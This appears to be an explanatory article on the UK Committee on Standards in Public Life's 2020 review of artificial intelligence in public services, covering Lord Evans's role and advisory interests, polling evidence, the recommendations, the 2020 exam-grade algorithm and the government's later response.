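The committee was probably trying to say that the results of machine learning can be hard to explain. Nobody writes down the rule that leads from the input to the output, so even the developer may struggle to say why a model produced a particular result. This has little to do with whether the results vary. A head teacher can have no idea why a model gave her school a certain score, even if it returns the same score every time.

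A broad scope suited an inquiry into standards, because a secret formula can treat people unfairly even if a person wrote it by hand. But it also makes AI use harder to record, because nobody can compile an overview without first deciding what to count. MLex noted that Britain had no comprehensive overview of where its public bodies used AI.

### Evans's predictions

Evans began his blog post with a warning about forecasts, citing Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be solved within two years. But he then confidently forecast that AI would "revolutionise our lives" and would surpass human expertise in law, medicine and policing within the next few years. He had been more cautious about the future in his 2012 lecture on security.

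He gave an example from each field. Software that processes language would predict the outcome of arbitration and keep hopeless cases out of the courts. Scanners would detect malignant melanomas more accurately than dermatologists, which would save lives and shorten treatment. Police forces would analyse records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. He said that all of these technologies were already here.

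The examples support a narrower claim than the forecast. A scanner that detects one kind of cancer better than dermatologists has surpassed them at only one of medicine's many tasks. The policing example has the same weakness as the Ofsted tool. Crime records depend partly on where officers have patrolled before, so a program that learns from them may keep sending officers to the same streets. Evans presented predictive policing only as a benefit, although a few lines later he named biased data as a concern, along with black boxes and the difficulty of ensuring that AI serves only the public good.

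He justified a separate review of the public sector by saying that people rightly expect a higher standard of conduct from those with "a collective responsibility for us all". He could have added that the public often has no alternative. A customer who distrusts a bank's software can change banks, but a visa applicant has to deal with the Home Office.

### The technology companies he advised

Evans held several roles in the technology industry while he chaired the committee. His official biography, *Lord Jonathan Evans KCB DL*, lists a directorship of Ark Data Centres and says he advised a number of unnamed private-sector boards in cyber security and technology. MLex reported that in June 2019, during the review, he was advising the AI companies Darktrace, which makes cyber security software, and Luminance, which makes software for lawyers.

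The Canary, a left-wing news site, later examined his entry in the committee's register of interests for a critical article about the committee's review of election finance. The entry listed the Ark directorship and seats on the advisory boards of Darktrace, Luminance and Quantexa, a data analytics company. The article does not give the date he joined Quantexa, which may have been after the AI review.

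According to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Latest Register of Interests*, members must disclose any interests that might influence their judgement, or that a reasonable member of the public might think could do so. The committee told The Canary that Evans had declared his interests openly, that MPs had discussed them before he took up the post, and that none of the organisations he advised worked in politics or elections. The last point concerned election finance, but the AI review was closer to his outside work because it covered companies that develop AI for public bodies.

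At the meeting of 10 January 2019, members noted Evans's "further assurances of no conflicts of interest or time" in his outside roles, and later discussed the planned work on AI. The January and February minutes record no declaration by him under the AI item, and they contain no undertaking about technology companies like the one he had given MPs about KPMG. None of this shows that the roles affected the review. In the interview that named Darktrace and Luminance, he argued that public bodies should demand more of the companies that sell them AI.

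## What did the AI review conclude, and what came of it?

The Committee on Standards in Public Life published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, on 10 February 2020. It concluded that the Seven Principles did not need rewriting and that Britain did not need an AI regulator, because public bodies could control the risks through ordinary risk management and existing regulators could adapt. But it also found that the government was failing on openness and that the rules for AI in the public sector had "significant deficiencies".

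### The evidence

The Committee on Standards in Public Life and its staff held 50 meetings and calls with experts and organisations, and three roundtables in London in May and June 2019, all of which Evans attended. The committee did not hold a formal public consultation, but it published 20 written submissions, from bodies including the British Computer Society and the Church of England. Darktrace, Luminance and Quantexa, the technology companies Evans is known to have advised, do not appear in the report's lists of witnesses.

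The polling company Deltapoll ran two focus groups, one with members of the public and one with front-line officials. It also surveyed 2,016 adults in Great Britain between 14 and 17 June 2019, asking how they would feel about the public sector using AI in six situations.

| Use of AI | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying fraud in immigration checks | 64% | 26% |
| Screening CVs for unqualified applicants | 53% | 33% |
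| Reading medical scans to diagnose cancer | 53% | 36% |
| Predicting which petty criminals will commit serious gun or knife crime | 40% | 47% |
| Devising a care plan for a seven-year-old with special educational needs | 34% | 51% |
| Evaluating whether to release a prisoner, by predicting reoffending | 22% | 67% |

Only 31% of respondents were confident that the government and public sector would use AI ethically, and 53% were not. When asked what would make them more comfortable, 69% chose a human operator with the final say and 66% chose a right of appeal to a human specialist. Approval by a "government ethics regulator" came last, at 36%. The committee did not use the 36% figure in its case against a regulator. It would have been weak support, because people who distrust the government may have disliked the word "government" rather than the idea of a regulator.

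The poll offered respondents no reassurance about bias, but most people in the focus groups thought biased data was a bigger problem than unexplained decisions or a lack of human responsibility. Two groups are too few to show how widely the public shares that view.

### Three principles under strain

Most of the public-sector AI that the Committee on Standards in Public Life saw was still in development or on trial, so its report is mainly about risks and contains few cases of proven harm. However, public bodies were already failing to be open about their use of AI. Staff at the Alan Turing Institute and the CDEI, who worked with the government on AI policy, could not find out which departments were using these systems. Most of what the public knew came from journalists and academics, who often had to rely on freedom of information requests. The committee wanted public bodies to disclose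 what a system was for, how they used it and how it affected people, but did not think they had to publish their source code.

On accountability, the committee thought it was too early to judge. It worried that software would make it unclear who had made a decision and leave officials unable to explain it. But it thought fears of "black box" systems might be overstated. Witnesses said most public bodies would be processing simple records, such as demographic data, for which a model that people can understand is about as accurate as one they can't. They saw a greater obstacle in buyers who never asked for explanations and suppliers who wanted to protect trade secrets.

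This reassurance depended partly on a forecast. Witnesses had told the committee that public bodies were unlikely to use very complex systems in the near future, such as those based on neural networks, whose logic is hard to trace. But by the time of the committee's 2023 survey, the Ministry of Defence had authorised some teams to use tools like ChatGPT, which runs on a large neural network, for specific tasks. The committee's argument still holds for a program that scores grant applications on a few known facts, but it is much less helpful when an official asks a chatbot for advice.

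The committee had "serious concern" about objectivity because of the risk teachers had seen in Ofsted's tool. Witnesses added that machine learning can also expose discrimination that nobody could measure before.

All three principles apply when Durham Constabulary uses a tool to help decide what to do with a suspect. The force began using the tool in 2017 to classify people by their risk of committing future crimes, based on details including age, gender and postcode. A custody officer considers the result when making the decision, which includes whether to offer a programme that keeps the case out of court. The committee quoted two barristers on the tool to illustrate discrimination law, but the committee's other tests apply to it equally well.

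Openness would require the force to tell the public that it uses the tool and what part the score plays. For accountability, the committee wanted operators to have the knowledge and power to intervene, and senior leaders to answer for adopting the system. If a custody officer approves every recommendation because she doesn't understand it or dares not overrule it, the software is in effect making the decision. The suspect would also need an explanation good enough to let them challenge the decision.

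Objectivity is the hardest of the three to satisfy here. A postcode can stand in for race, so leaving race out of the data does not remove racial bias. Leaving out gender could even make the tool less fair, because women reoffend less often than men and a model that ignores this will tend to overestimate their risk. The committee's witnesses doubted that any system could be free of bias. Oliver Buckley, the CDEI's executive director, suggested that being unaware of a system's biases was unacceptable, and that the system's users should have to justify how they relied on it.

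The committee did oppose full automation in such cases. It thought a public body might fully automate text reminders about council tax, but not parole decisions.

### The 15 recommendations

Eight recommendations were for the government, regulators and other national bodies. The committee asked them to:

- explain which of three overlapping sets of ethical principles officials should follow, and make the guidance easier to use
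- have public bodies publish a statement of how their AI complies with the law before deploying it
- produce guidance on applying the Equality Act 2010 to AI
- make the CDEI an independent statutory adviser
- write ethical standards into tenders and contracts
- help buyers find products that meet those standards
- make AI impact assessments mandatory and publish them
- set guidelines on what public bodies should disclose about their systems.

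The other seven recommendations were for public and private providers of public services. Before deploying a system, providers should assess its effect on public standards and consider the full diversity of the people it will serve. Afterwards they should make clear who is responsible for it, monitor its performance, open it to scrutiny, tell people how to appeal and keep training their staff.

The committee's most demanding proposal was for impact assessments. It had heard that public bodies often carried them out as a formality after approving a project. The committee wanted an assessment before every deployment of machine learning, repeated as the system developed. Someone other than the organisation that wanted to use the system would set the questions. Several witnesses praised Canada's version, a compulsory questionnaire that produces a risk score. In its formal recommendation, the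 committee said assessments should be mandatory but asked the government only to "consider" how to fit such a requirement into existing processes, which made it easy for ministers to avoid imposing one.

In *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), a Committee on Standards in Public Life blog post published with the report, Evans wrote, "We do not call for a change in the law." He meant that data protection and equality law already gave a sound basis for controlling AI. But the summary is odd, because Parliament would have had to legislate to make the CDEI a statutory body, and his own foreword called for "enforceable regulation" on transparency and bias.

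His confidence in data protection law also depended on how officials and courts interpreted the word "solely". The law restricted important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and some legal experts warned that a glance from an official might be enough to avoid the restriction. The committee was satisfied by guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. However, the safeguard the public liked best, a human with the final say, is easy to fake.

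### A regulator or an adviser?

Two contributors to the wider debate wanted something stronger. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called in 2019 for an independent regulator of algorithms staffed by technical experts, lawyers and ethicists. He thought the government lacked the expertise to handle such large and impenetrable issues. Emma Carmel, a social policy academic at Bath University, suggested in evidence to the committee that a statutory body could license the technology, much as another licenses fertility treatment.

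The committee agreed that AI needed more scrutiny but thought a single regulator impractical. The risks of a tool for reading scans differ from those of a tool for policing, and a new regulator would overlap with those already responsible for each field. The committee preferred existing regulators to adapt, with help from a central body that would advise them and look for gaps in the rules. This body would need to be fully independent of government. The CDEI had many of the right skills, but its purpose was unclear and it had no statutory basis. In *Lord Evans*, an article for Civil Service World, Evans (2020) rejected the idea of a "super regulator" and said that every organisation using AI had to "step up".

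The committee's own report contains the best argument against this plan. Doctors were confident about AI because medicine already had a strict system for testing new technology. Policing had no clear process for evaluating or buying AI tools, and the committee judged policing far more typical of the public sector. Relying on existing regulators therefore works well in hospitals but poorly in many other public services, where an adviser could point out gaps in regulation but not fill them.

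The committee also decided against a central register of AI systems. It feared overwhelming bureaucracy, noted that similar databases of government contracts were incomplete and hard to search, and thought people would look on the website of the body concerned instead. In March 2022 a House of Lords committee that had examined new technology in the justice system disagreed. According to Wired-Gov, it wanted legislation to set clear principles, a register of algorithms and a "kitemark" to certify quality.

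### The exam grades of 2020

Six months after the report, the committee had a widely known case in the government's handling of A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Schools had closed because of coronavirus and students could not sit the exams, so the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to calculate grades, which caused an outcry.

*Decision-making by algorithm must meet Nolan's tests* (2020), a Committee on Standards in Public Life blog post apparently by Evans, applied the three principles to the exam grades. It said that people could judge the grades only if they knew the evidence and assumptions behind them. Critics said that the model relied so heavily on schools' past results that it favoured weaker candidates at good schools over strong ones at schools with a poor record. The post conceded that it was hard to say what was fair in the circumstances,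 and noted that exam boards had long used algorithms to set results, though with better data.

Its firmest point was that "accountability cannot be outsourced to an algorithm". Whoever chose to adopt a system had to answer for what it did. Evans had made a similar point to council leaders in February, telling them in The MJ, a local government magazine, that staff could not take a "computer says no" approach. The post does not say who should have answered for the grades, and the rule is harder to apply when one body sets the aim and another builds the model.

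### The government's reply

Ministers took 15 months to respond. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (2021) answered the eight recommendations addressed to national bodies. Matt Warman, the minister, thanked Evans for his forbearance and said several government initiatives were closely aligned with the report.

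The review's recommendations were followed on some points. The government published guidelines on buying AI in June 2020 and opened an online marketplace whose suppliers had to meet a baseline ethical standard. It gathered its guidance on one web page and explained which principles applied in which context, though it did not choose a single set. The Equality and Human Rights Commission agreed to write the guidance on discrimination and published it in 2022.

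The government's reply was weaker where the committee had asked for an obligation. The government did not agree to make public bodies publish legal statements, but promised to pilot a way of being more open about algorithms. It offered the questions in its Data Ethics Framework, which project teams could use to score their own work, instead of mandatory impact assessments. It had not decided whether to give the CDEI a statutory basis. Three regulators had formed a forum to coordinate their work on digital markets, and a group of 32 regulators and other organisations was discussing AI.

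### Evans returns to the subject

The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made parts of the report look dated. In *AI brings potentially huge benefits to the public sector*, a May 2023 blog post from the Committee on Standards in Public Life, Evans was still enthusiastic about the technology and still thought the seven principles were valid. He wanted government and regulators to "act swiftly to keep up with the pace of AI innovation".

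In July he wrote to ministers, officials, 49 regulators and 31 public bodies to ask what they had done about the recommendations. He also asked the Prime Minister's adviser for an introductory meeting (*Lord Evans to PM Adviser on AI*). The following month the Committee on Standards in Public Life (2023) gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. It called AI regulation "an issue of immense and immediate importance" and acknowledged that its 2020 evidence might no longer be comprehensive. It did not withdraw its advice against a single regulator, but said most regulators lacked the expertise and resources to deal with generative AI. It also complained that the CDEI's functions were still unclear, which might leave a significant gap.

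The judgement about regulators drew on a survey from November 2020, in which most said they were only beginning to think about AI. The replies to Evans's letters were more encouraging, and most of them arrived after the evidence to the Lords. The Committee on Standards in Public Life summarised them in a progress report in 2024, after he had left. Only three of the regulators that answered had not adapted their practices to AI. One of them, the Office of Rail and Road, blamed a lack of in-house skills. Several others wanted more help, and the nursing regulator suggested a pooled team of experts. The statistics regulator said an assurance body like the one the committee had proposed would be useful.

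These answers probably make the system look better than it is. Only 25 of the 49 regulators and 13 of the 31 public bodies replied, and one of those public bodies had nothing to report. Organisations had less reason to reply if they had done little. The committee did not check the replies, and it said that its report was not an assessment of AI policy.

Most of the public bodies were at an early stage with AI. The Department for Work and Pensions used it to detect fraud and error, but said it did not let AI replace human judgement in deciding or denying payments. Kent Police was developing a model to help decide which crimes it was most likely to solve. Four years after the report, the committee was still working on the central question of its chapter on accountability. In March 2024 it held a seminar on what office holders would need before they could comfortably answer for decisions made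 by AI, according to its *AI Seminar Summary Note* (2024).

### What became of the main proposals

The plan for the CDEI failed. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and said its main job was to develop tools and techniques to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The unit still gave regulators some support, but the government gave the work of monitoring risks and coordinating regulators to its own central function, which could not have the independence the committee wanted. Ministers did follow the other half of the recommendation, leaving AI to existing regulators and giving them £10 million to develop their capabilities.

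The proposal for mandatory impact assessments made little more progress. The 2024 progress report describes individual efforts, such as the Department for Work and Pensions adding questions about AI to its data protection assessments, but no general duty to assess a system's effect on public standards.

Procurement also remained unresolved. In 2024 the government planned to set a minimum standard for companies selling AI and to consult on making it compulsory for public contracts. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) reported concerns that a few large technology companies dominated the market and that the government's approach to buying was not getting the best from all suppliers. The government also issued a new AI Playbook for officials in 2025, the latest attempt at the usable guidance that Evans's committee had requested.

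The government went furthest on disclosure. The promised pilot became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them. In February 2024 the government said it would make the standard compulsory for all departments and extend it to the wider public sector over time. Evans's committee can claim some credit, though the Law Society and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had also pressed for more openness.

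A claimant can learn from a published record that a department uses a tool, but not whether the tool played a part in her case, and without knowing that she may not think to appeal. In 2020 the committee had recommended that providers always tell people how to challenge AI-assisted decisions. Parallel Parliament's *Public Bodies* (2025) records that in June 2025 a member of the Lords was still asking whether public bodies should inform people when they automate a decision about them. Lord Vallance replied for the government that it was committed to adopting AI safely and ethically.
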